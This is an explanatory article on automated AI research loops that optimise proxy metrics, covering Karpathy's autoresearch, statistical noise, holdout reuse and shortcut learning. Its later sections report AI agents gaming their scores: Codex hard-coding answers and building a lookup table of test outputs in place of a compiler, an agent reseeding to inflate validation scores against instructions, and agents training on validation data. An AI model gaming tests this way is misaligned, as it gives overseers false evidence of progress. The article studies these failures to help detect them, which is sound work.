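# Automated research loops that optimise a proxy metric: how they fail and how review catches the failures

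## How the research loop works and what its score measures

An autoresearch loop is an automated cycle in which an AI agent edits a piece of software, usually the code that trains a machine-learning model, and a program scores the result. If the score improves, the loop keeps the edit. Otherwise, the loop undoes it and the agent tries something else. The loop can run unattended, and researchers use it to test far more ideas than they could by hand. Most of these ideas are small changes, such as a different learning rate or batch size.

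The intended goal is what developers want from a model, such as sound reasoning or working code. Judging this takes time and money, and a loop that runs hundreds of experiments needs a score that a computer can produce in minutes. The loop therefore optimises a substitute score, called the proxy metric, and keeps or rejects each edit based on the proxy alone. The edits it retains, called the kept changes, may add up to a better model, or they may improve the proxy without doing anything else the developers wanted.

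### The algorithm

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, followed such loops over 500 rounds and describe them as having four parts: a training pipeline, meaning a set of source files; a language model that proposes edits; an executor that runs the edited files and returns a score; and a rule for accepting or rejecting the edit. One round goes like this:

1. The agent reads the current code and a summary of earlier attempts, and proposes an edit.
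2. The executor runs the edited code.
3. The evaluator, which is the code or service that computes the score, scores the outcome.
4. If the new score beats the score of the current code by more than a margin ε, the edit stays. Otherwise the loop restores the old code.
5. The next round starts from whatever code is now in place.

The margin ε is there because scores wobble a little from run to run. With ε at zero, any improvement counts, however tiny.

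Because of step 5, an edit accepted by mistake becomes part of the baseline, and the agent builds every later edit on top of it. The rule doesn't recheck whether old edits still help. A useless change stays unless the agent happens to propose removing it and the score happens to improve without it.

### One cycle of Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, the program that popularised the name. Karpathy (2026) sums up its design as "One GPU, one file, one metric." The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which holds a small GPT-style language model, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop. The agent is supposed to leave a second file, `prepare.py`, alone. That file holds the data handling and the evaluator. The human writes the third file, `program.md`, a page of plain-language instructions to the agent.

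*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a list of edits that a published run kept. One edit halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. (A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one.) To test this edit, the agent changes the number in `train.py` and commits the file to git, which stores each version of the code. It then starts a training run, which stops after five minutes by the clock, not counting startup and compilation. The evaluator scores the finished model on validation text, which the model did not train on, and the agent reads the score from the output and logs it. If the score beats the best so far, the commit stays; if not, the agent reverts to the previous one. The first experiment of a session runs the unmodified code to set a baseline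 score. After that, according to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the agent's instructions are to loop forever. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night.

The five-minute limit puts very different edits on one scale. A larger model, for example, learns more from each update but gets through fewer of them, and the final score reflects both effects. The limit also narrows the search to code that reaches the lowest loss after five minutes on one particular GPU. Karpathy concedes that, for this reason, results from different machines are not comparable. Halving the batch helps under the limit because more updates fit into the five minutes, and a user who wrote up an overnight run for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, also found that it helped. It might not help a model that trains for days.

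Karpathy marks `prepare.py`, which contains the scoring code, "do not modify", but no technical barrier in the setup he describes stops the agent from changing it. He also advises users to "disable all permissions" when they start the agent, presumably meaning the prompts at which a coding agent asks for approval.

### Bits per byte

The score in autoresearch is validation bits per byte (`val_bpb` in the code), which measures how well the model predicts text. Lower is better. A "gain" in any score means an improvement, so a gain in `val_bpb` is a decrease.

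For each token in the validation text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability: close to zero if the model was nearly certain of the right token, large if it thought the token unlikely. Losses in natural logarithms come in units called nats. The documentation page nanochat's *Loss evaluation* (nanochat is Karpathy's larger training project, from which autoresearch takes its code) gives the formula:

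bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × total bytes of text)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. The sum leaves out special tokens that correspond to no text and so have a length of zero bytes.

Suppose the text is " the cat sat", which is 12 bytes including the leading space. The tokenizer splits it into three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The losses are 0.693, 2.079 and 2.773 nats, which sum to 5.545. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts the sum to 8 bits, and dividing by 12 bytes gives a score of 0.667 bits per byte.

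If the agent switches to a vocabulary in which " the cat" is a single token, and the model gives that token a probability of 1/16 and " sat" 1/16 as before, the total loss is still 5.545 nats. That loss is now spread over two tokens, so the average per token rises from 1.85 to 2.77 even though the model predicts the text equally well. Bits per byte stays at 0.667. Karpathy chose the metric for this property, because an agent free to change the architecture could otherwise change the score just by splitting the text into different tokens.

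A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it. Plain text takes eight bits per byte to store, and the first model on nanochat's public leaderboard scored 0.748 bits per byte, so in principle it could compress the validation text to a little over nine percent of its size.

Bits per byte depends on the text it is measured on, so it can compare two models only on the same text. In March 2026 nanochat moved to a new training dataset and its validation figure dropped from 0.746 to 0.719; Karpathy warns in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that the two figures are not comparable. The score is also an average over the whole sample, some 21 million tokens in the public version of autoresearch, and doesn't separately measure whether the model can answer a question or follow an argument.

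### What Karpathy's runs produced

The most widely quoted figures come from a two-day run. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that 20 of about 700 experiments produced improvements, and that Karpathy got an 11% speedup when he applied those 20 changes to a larger model. According to Karpathy's notes on the leaderboard, the run used a private version of autoresearch and a 12-layer model, so the figures do not describe the public repository.

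The leaderboard ranks entries by "time to GPT-2" rather than bits per byte. This is how long eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a composite of 22 benchmarks. After Karpathy moved the changes to a 24-layer model, that time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Retesting would have to show how far such changes hold up at larger scale. He used part of the improvement to train on less data per parameter, and he stopped cutting data before CORE required it. Five identical runs averaged 0.2690 on CORE, comfortably over the threshold of 0.2565, but the validation loss was only just better than the previous record's, at 0.71808 against 0.71854. Karpathy therefore chose where to stop based on validation loss, the stricter of the two metrics.

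Other runs kept a larger share of their experiments than the 3% kept in the longer run. Garry's List reports 15 kept out of 83 (18%) for the public version, and the O'Reilly user's agent kept 9 of 40 (about 22%), discarded 28 and crashed on 3. The shorter runs may have kept more because easy gains come first. But the code and starting points also differed, and the 3% is based on twenty reported improvements, which may not include every kept commit.

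Kahn writes that some critics saw little here beyond AutoML, the older practice of letting an algorithm search over model settings. Karpathy replied that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far stronger than those methods. Soon after, in a comment on Hacker News (2026), he described a second round that cut the time to GPT-2 from 1.80 hours to 1.65. In that round the agent, told to look for ideas in a related project, wrote new architectural components as well as tuning the old ones. The critics also have a point, since much of what the first runs kept was tuning. But the agent's freedom to write code is the difference that matters for the score's reliability, because a conventional tuner that picks a learning rate from a list cannot rewrite the test.

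### Forerunners and variants

Language models were paired with automatic evaluators before autoresearch. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) had a model write short programs for mathematical problems, scored them automatically and gave the best back to the model to build on. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), extended the method to larger bodies of code. Both systems keep a population of candidate programs, whereas Karpathy's loop follows a single line of commits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, mentions AlphaEvolve's faster GPU code and autoresearch's gains in nanochat, and lists both as anecdotes about autonomous contributions to AI research.

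Current loops vary in what they edit and in how many agents do the editing. He et al. ran theirs on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and on post-training, where the loop trained one pretrained model to follow instructions and another to solve school mathematics. In a fourth task, the loop edited only the prompts around a model with fixed weights. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave agents tables of synthetic data and a prediction script to improve. Loops can also edit code that involves no model. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant on Liquid, his company's template engine, and Willison relays the result as 53% faster parsing and rendering. As for scale, the O'Reilly account mentions a team that ran 910 autoresearch experiments across 16 GPUs, and Karpathy told his followers that he wants the next version to resemble a research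 community more than a single PhD student.

He also claimed that an agent swarm can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a proxy that takes less compute to evaluate, such as training a smaller network. His own run used such a proxy. The loop measured only the loss of a small model, which stood in for the loss of a larger one, which stood in for benchmark results, which stand in for how useful people find the model.

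### Validation, held-out tests and Goodhart's law

A validation score is the score the loop uses to select experiments. A held-out test uses data or tasks whose scores play no part in that selection. The two are easy to confuse because the model has not trained on the data in either case. But when a loop picks the winners of 700 experiments by their score on one sample of text, its selections carry information about that sample, even if no model trained on it.

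He and colleagues keep one set of "audit" scores that the proposing agent never sees. In their improved version of the loop, a gate checks those scores every ten rounds and can undo recent edits. Because the audit can influence the outcome this way, they don't call it fully held out, and they reserve a separate "blind" set that no part of the loop reads. In their pretraining task, the ordinary loop lowered its own validation loss by 0.142 nats per token, but lowered loss on text from outside the loop by only 0.058.

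A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. Changing the seed changes the score even when the method stays the same.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is specified or measured. Prasad and colleagues add that the inflated score does not generalise. They use the term both for agents that exploit quirks of the data and for agents that tamper with the evaluator. In their experiments, the evaluator was read-only and the quirks were in the data.

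The loop is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it to guide policy. Among models that people build for ordinary reasons, those with lower loss are usually more capable. But a loop that selects edits only for low loss will also keep edits that lower the loss without making the model more capable, and it finds more of them the harder it searches. Later writers have divided the law into four forms.

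### Five ways a score can rise

A kept change shows that the score improved, which has five possible explanations. More than one can be true of the same change.

1. The model improved. The edit makes training more effective, and the benefit appears with other seeds, on other text and in use.
2. The run was lucky. When Karpathy ran one nanochat training command seven times without changing anything, the CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. A loop that tries hundreds of edits and keeps the winners will keep some that merely drew a good number.
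3. The edit fits the scored data. It suits the particular validation sample, or it relies on a data shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answers without the skill under test. On other data the advantage shrinks or disappears.
4. The edit subverts the measurement. The agent alters the evaluator, say, or gets hold of the answers, and the score no longer reflects the task at all.
5. The metric differs from the goal. Here the evaluator works as designed and the gain is real and repeatable, but it is a gain in something the developers did not want, or not at that price. The halved batch size may be a mild case. It won under the five-minute limit, while Karpathy found that a 26-layer nanochat model does better with a batch twice the default size.

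## How chance makes useless changes look like improvements

A research loop usually tests each edit with a single training run, and the score depends partly on the seed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026), which describes a loop that develops spacecraft controllers, distinguishes f(θ; s), the score of configuration θ when trained with seed s, from F(θ), the average of that score over all seeds. The loop searches using single samples of f, but whether an edit helps depends on F. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this, because an edit changes the course of training, and the same seed then affects the score differently.

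### A hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose a loop scores a baseline and then 100 edits, none of which has any effect. Higher scores are better, and each score is the same true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Like autoresearch, the loop keeps an edit if its score beats the best so far.

The first edit has an even chance of beating the baseline, since both scores come from the same distribution. The second edit has to be the highest of three scores, which happens one time in three. In general, edit number k has to be the highest of k + 1 scores, with probability 1/(k + 1). Adding these up gives the expected number of kept changes:

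1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 = H₁₀₁ − 1 ≈ 4.2

Here H₁₀₁ is a harmonic number, the sum of 1/1, 1/2 and so on down to 1/101. The best score at the end is the highest of 101 draws, which on average lies about 2.5σ above the true value. So the log shows about four improvements and a total gain of about 2.5σ, even though the code is no better than when the loop started. A plot of the best score would rise in steps that get rarer with time, just as it would if the progress were real but had diminishing returns.

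The lucky record also blocks real improvements. An edit with a true gain of σ beats an ordinary baseline score 76% of the time, but has about a 7% chance of beating a record that is 2.5σ above the baseline's true score.

Large real gains also make the problem worse. An edit that helps by much more than σ easily beats the old record, but its score is again a single draw, so the next useless edit has roughly an even chance of beating it. With four such gains spread evenly through 100 trials, the loop could keep about 13 useless changes, or about three for every real one.

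The number of kept changes is therefore a poor guide to the number of real improvements. Karpathy's two-day run kept 20 of about 700 edits. If all 700 had done nothing, the loop would have kept about six on average, but with three large, well-spaced gains among otherwise useless edits, it would have kept about 22. More of the changes in the actual run were probably real than in that example, because many edits make a model worse and a loop rarely keeps those, which leaves fewer edits that could be kept by chance. The speedup that the 20 changes gave a larger model is good evidence that the set as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how many of them contributed.

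### Rescoring and margins

A loop can avoid the stale record by rerunning the current code for every comparison. Each comparison is then between two fresh draws, so a useless edit scores higher half the time. Out of 100 useless edits, the loop keeps about 50, far more than before. The kept edits show an average gain of 1.1σ, so the gains in the log add up to an apparent improvement of 56σ.

Rescoring keeps the current score unbiased, since a fresh score of the final code averages the same as the baseline. But the useless edits still accumulate in the code, along with mildly harmful ones. An edit that worsens the true score by σ/2 still beats the current code in 36% of comparisons.

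The loop therefore also needs a margin. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation, or standard error, of √2σ. If an edit has to win by two standard errors, or 2.8σ, a useless edit passes only 2.3% of the time, but an edit with a true gain of σ passes only about 10% of the time. Averaging several runs of each version shrinks the standard error, and the margin with it, but every extra run takes time that the loop could use to test a new idea.

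### How much of a recorded gain is real

Even a gain that clears the margin is probably smaller than it looks. Write the observed gain of an edit as x = g + e, where g is the true gain and e is noise. Suppose that the true gains of the edits an agent proposes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. (Here σ means the noise in the measured gain as a whole. If the gain is the difference between two single runs, this is √2 times the noise of one run.)

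The expected value of g, given x, is x multiplied by Cov(g, x)/Var(x). Because g and e are independent, the covariance is τ² and the variance is τ² + σ². So:

expected true gain = observed gain × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

On average, only part of an observed gain is real, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. If the standard deviation of true gains (τ) is twice that of the noise (σ), 80% of an observed gain is real on average. If τ is half of σ, only 20% is real, so an observed gain of 0.010 bits per byte reflects a true gain of about 0.002. The real share tends to fall over a long run because the agent uses up the edits with large effects while the noise stays the same.

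The formula also assumes that the average edit is neutral, which is optimistic. If the average true gain is −σ/2, and τ is again σ/2, then an edit with an observed gain of 2σ has an expected true gain of zero. The formula also assumes that true gains are normally distributed. If most edits do nothing and a few help enormously, it underestimates the expected true gain when the observed gain is very large and overestimates it when the observed gain is small.

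Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, measured the shrinkage in a working loop. Their agents tried to improve models that predict properties of drug molecules, and they scored each selected configuration once on test data whose labels the search had never read. On a suite of 22 datasets, the best set of edits to the model code raised the validation score by an average of 4.1% over the baseline, but the test score by only 0.3%. They attribute the drop to selection variance, the effect of taking the best of many trials on a small validation set. On another suite, where edits to the model code led the gains, the agent's test improvement was 4.2%, compared with 0.6% for a conventional tuning program with the same number of trials. A loop of this kind can therefore find real improvements, but its validation scores alone did not show which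 suite had them.

### Reusing one validation set

Random seeds add noise that differs between training runs. The validation data also adds noise because it is a finite sample, but this noise stays the same for the whole session. Rescoring an edit with ten new seeds doesn't remove it, because all ten scores come from the same sample.

The damage is small if nobody reacts to the scores. Suppose a developer writes down k models in advance and measures each one's error rate on n examples. A standard result, which combines Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the models, limits the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε:

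Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Solving for ε gives an error bound of order √(log k / n), which grows slowly with the number of models k. With n = 4,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.2 percentage points for 100 models and 4.0 points for 10,000.

An agent in a loop does react to the scores, and the bound then no longer applies. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the difference with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The attacker knows nothing about the task, which is to guess n hidden yes-or-no labels:

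1. Submit k random lists of guesses and read off the score of each.
2. Throw away every list that scored worse than 50%.
3. For each label, take a majority vote among the lists that remain.

Each surviving list is right slightly more than half the time on these labels, by an amount of order 1/√n. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the voted list beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/n). With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, it scores about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single random list. On any other labels, the voted list scores 50%. Making 100 times as many submissions multiplies the √k term by ten, while the bound for models chosen in advance barely changes.

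An analyst can overfit a holdout set unintentionally while following a procedure that looks sensible. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates this using data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the labels in the training data, checked each correlation on a holdout set of 10,000 examples, and combined 500 of the attributes that passed. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

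An autoresearch agent has much less control than this over individual predictions, because it is hard to steer how a change to a learning rate or a layer affects any one validation example. But each edit builds on the ones before it, and if several happen to suit the same validation set, their advantages can add up in the same way.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The remedies in both papers restrict what the analyst learns from each query. In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, the analyst can query the holdout data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model that the analyst submits, Thresholdout compares the average score on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout data except that the averages are close. If they differ by more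 than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering queries.

With Thresholdout, the number of questions an analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that only a limited number of them expose overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. But the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, and the proof covers scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly apply to bits per byte.

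The Ladder is simpler and closer to what a research loop already does. It releases a new score, rounded, only if the submission beats the previous best by a margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the number of improvements of that size is limited, which limits how many different histories the analyst can react to. Blum and Hardt prove that this keeps the error of the best score within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even against an attacker. They also show that no method can do better than order √(log k / n). A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference in loss between the new submission and the previous best, compared example by example.

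Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, extended the idea with research agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, a single bit per attempt. They allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which makes about 14 million possible histories. However capable the agent, its seventh improvement can therefore be one of at most 14 million different models, and a union bound can cover them all. With 5,000 validation examples, the score at the seventh improvement is accurate to within 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. This margin is larger than most gains a loop would report, though a sharper version of the bound roughly halves it in favourable cases. The observed gaps ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

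On all eight datasets, the agents given so little information did as well on held-out data as agents that saw the full numerical score, or slightly better.

Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check for clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder, which may explain why they overfit less than theory allows. Autoresearch keeps edits by a similar rule, but it requires no minimum improvement, and the agent sees the exact score of every experiment, including those it reverts. The Ladder also doesn't correct for lucky seeds. It judges finished models, and a model from a lucky training run may really be slightly better than others trained with the same code, so an edit can be credited with a gain that came from the seed.

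### Research agents on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests agents on machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. An agent typically tries many solutions and submits the one with the best validation score. The benchmark then grades that submission on separate test data to determine whether it would have won a medal. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 experiments with an earlier agent, AIRA-dojo, in which choosing the final solution by test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

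Better selection could not recover all of the 9 to 13 points, because some of them come from selecting on noise in the test data. Picking by test score means taking the highest of many noisy test results and then using that same result as the final grade, including any luck that raised it.

The AIRA-dojo team also found that test results stopped improving during long runs while validation scores kept rising, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They first reproduced the problem by letting agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores. The agents' average leaderboard position was at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. The team then fixed one split in advance, hid its labels from the agents, scored every candidate outside the agents' workspace, and kept a further set of data for the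 final choice. With these changes, the average was at the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. Selecting by test score would have added only about four percentile points.

They blame the earlier decline on evaluation noise rather than overfitting. When each candidate is scored on its own split of the data, the search favours candidates that got an easy split, and a bug in the scoring code can produce a perfect score that no later candidate can beat. Choosing the final solution on fresh data made only a marginal difference, whereas it should have helped a lot if the agents had overfitted the fixed search data. This evidence is fairly convincing, although the new protocol changed several things at once and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. They add that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

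### An agent that searched for luck

In these cases, the loop or its agent picks up lucky scores by accident, but an agent can also look for them deliberately. One developer described a personal project in which Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, wrote an algorithm that redraws an image as polygons, matching the original as closely as possible. The agent had a set of images to experiment with and could submit solutions to a service that reported their scores on hidden validation images. It had no access to a third set of images. The developer told the agent that this third set was the true goal, that the other two were only proxies, and that it should not overfit them.

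The agent had to make 20 submissions. The last 13 were all variations of one algorithm with different random seeds.

The best of 13 draws of pure noise lies about 1.7σ above the average, so reseeding was an effective way to raise the validation score. It was close to useless for the goal in the instructions, because there is no reason to expect a seed that happens to suit one set of images to suit another. The developer had expected the wording of the instructions to prevent this. This is a single informal account, but agents in other unattended runs have resubmitted unchanged work to get another draw from a noisy judge. The arithmetic for useless edits applies exactly to reseeding, but an agent can choose to spend its whole budget on reseeding.

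### The record of reused benchmarks

When people checked, human researchers' results were mostly not badly inflated by years of reusing the same test sets, although the theory suggests they should be. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come from fitting the old test set, they should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

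Roelofs and others also compared the public leaderboards of over a hundred Kaggle competitions, which entrants could consult as they worked, with the final rankings on separate data. Bertran and colleagues report that this comparison found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Automated tuning has a slightly worse record. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them. The overfitting was substantial for some flexible models when the tuner relied on a single validation split, and more elaborate resampling largely removed it.

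Whether this record carries over to agents depends on the conditions. Bertran and colleagues tested this with Claude agents that ran for up to several hundred iterations on tasks from census data to language modelling. As long as the agents saw only scores, validation and held-out results stayed close together on all eight datasets. They propose that this happens because successful strategies are short. To test the explanation, they had a model compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, then gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent matched the original or fell short by no more than 5%. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens can encode few of the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

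Their validation sets were large, however, with at least 5,000 examples each. The molecular datasets on which most of the gain vanished were often small, so the noise was presumably large compared with the effects the agents were looking for. Access to the validation examples also matters. When Bertran and colleagues let agents read these examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded improvements had a validation result more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents working from short prompts could not reproduce any of those 38. The same test would probably miss a lucky seed, because a seed fits easily into a short prompt.

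## Fitting the scored data: memorised answers and shortcuts

Some gains disappear on new data even though they were not due to luck. An edit can raise the score with every seed because it suits the particular examples the evaluator uses. This can happen in two ways.

The cruder way is to store the answers. Suppose a program gets 180 of 200 visible examples right, and an agent writes the correct answers to the other 20 into the code. The score rises from 90% to 100%, but a test on any fresh set of examples will show that the program still gets only about 90% right.

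A data shortcut is harder to expose. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 20% of the second's. A model that labels every scan from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every scan from the second "healthy" is right 80% of the time without using any information about the lungs. It will also be right 80% of the time on fresh scans from the same two hospitals, however many are tested.

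Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguish the two failures by the test that exposes them. A model that has overfitted does well on its training data but badly on new data from the same distribution, meaning data produced by the same process. A model that uses a shortcut does well on both and fails only on out-of-distribution data, which differs systematically from the training data. They demonstrate shortcut use by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

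### Memorised verses

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents a problem from a product of their own, a Telegram bot that checks how well users have memorised the Quran. Speech-recognition software turns each recording into text, with errors and without vowel marks. A program then has to work out which verses the user recited and divide the transcript among them. If the recording isn't a recitation at all, the program should reject it. The score adds up three kinds of error:

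score = detection error + split error + rejection error

Detection error measures how far the program's set of verses differs from the correct set. Split error is the share of words that the program puts in the wrong verse, and rejection error is the share of non-recitations that it fails to reject. A perfect program scores zero. The agents started from a program that rejected everything and so scored 2.0, with the maximum on the first two errors and zero on the third.

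The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had three runs, with the same instructions and a budget of 30 experiments or one hour. They could not edit the evaluator, but in the first study the loop scored them on all 258 recordings and held none out. After each experiment, a failure report also printed the correct verse numbers for the recordings the program got wrong.

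All six runs produced much the same method. Their programs standardised the spelling, used short sequences of words to find the right chapter, and then aligned the transcript with the verses. After 13 experiments, Codex was modestly ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044 against 0.062 to 0.088 for Claude. Claude stopped at about that point in every run and described the remaining failures in its notes as "structurally unwinnable". Codex ran up to 30 experiments and finished with an average of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude.

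Codex gained much of that final lead by writing special cases for individual recordings. One of its programs contained an entry that matched a single garbled transcript and returned the correct verse. The researchers counted the hard-coded verse ids by searching the final code for six-digit strings, the format of ids in this dataset. They found 39, 19 and 41 in the three Codex programs and none in Claude's. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the answer key, which got about 0.008 when the researchers ran it through the evaluator. This was possible because two recordings had inconsistent labels. The instructions did not forbid memorising answers. Their only relevant rule was to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions.

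### The second study and its reversal

For the second study, the researchers changed the setup in four ways at once. They set aside 107 recordings as a held-out test, which left 151 for the loop. They also removed the correct answers from the failure report, told both agents that a held-out test existed and that memorised answers would not carry over to it, and blocked each run from accessing the other runs' files.

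This time, the Codex programs contained no hard-coded verse ids. The averages over three runs were as follows; lower is better.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

A single recording makes Codex's average on the held-out recordings twice as bad as Claude's. Only two of the held-out recordings were not recitations, so a program that wrongly accepted one of them added 0.5 to its score, and one Codex program did. On detection and splitting alone, Codex's method transferred better than Claude's and varied less between runs.

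Before the second study, the researchers predicted that Codex's scores would worsen much more than Claude's on held-out recordings. Codex's scores worsened by 0.231 on average and Claude's by 0.052, but without the one misjudged recording the figures would be 0.065 and 0.052. Codex's extra work on the visible recordings apparently helped it little on the held-out ones but did no harm. The comparison doesn't show how the memorising programs from the first study would have done on new recordings, because the loop had already used all the recordings.

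With three runs per agent, the evidence would be weak even if every Codex run had beaten every Claude run. If the agents were equally good, that would still happen one time in 20, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05. The actual reversal is less clear-cut, since Claude's best run scored 0.0796 on the held-out recordings, ahead of two of the three Codex runs. The counts of hard-coded answers are better evidence, because anyone can repeat them on the published code. But they cover only six programs, written for one task by particular versions of two agents that ran on different days. The researchers don't claim that Codex generally memorises or that Claude doesn't. They point out that both agents reward hacked in EvilGenie, an earlier benchmark in which agents could hard-code test cases.

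The study also can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. In their conclusion, Askarbekuly and colleagues credit the paragraph that warned the agents about the held-out test, but they acknowledge elsewhere that confirming this would take an experiment that varied only that paragraph. A held-out test that the agents didn't know about would probably have changed little, because the loop still scored them on the visible recordings, where memorised answers would have helped. The warning and the missing answers are therefore the likelier causes.

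The best program has replaced the bot's old pipeline, which people had built by hand over several months. Its error on the held-out recordings was 0.079, against 0.760 for the old pipeline, which the researchers call a tenfold improvement. Most of that difference again comes from one recording, which the old pipeline wrongly accepted. Without that recording, the old pipeline's error would have been 0.26, so the new program has roughly a third of the error. The researchers also chose this program by its held-out score, so the score slightly overstates its performance.

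Hard-coded answers are easy to find in a short program, but they are harder to find when an agent trains a model, because they can end up in the weights. Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The agents often trained on those examples, either directly or by mixing them into the training data, and the validation score kept rising while the held-out score stalled or fell. A fresh agent given only a short description of the strategy could not match the inflated scores. Testing for overfitting this way caught all 38 inflated results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

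### Visible and held-out tests in larger programs

The recitation programs ran to a few hundred lines. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for similar behaviour in much larger ones. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests, and the researchers score the result on a second set that the agent never sees. A visible test checks one feature at a time. A held-out test combines several, for example in a database query that joins two tables, groups the rows and then filters the groups. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The measure is:

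gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests whichever model they used, but the gap was larger for weaker models and tended to grow with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which reflects the worst runs, widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, though, and there were exceptions to the trend among both small and large tasks.

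In the most extreme case they describe, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote code that recognised each test program and returned the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table-based program because it had the higher visible score.

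Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an agent can also leave a gap without gaming the tests. Their follow-up experiment, which added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged, supports this reading. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others. The researchers suspect that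 some of these combinations are difficult to get right.

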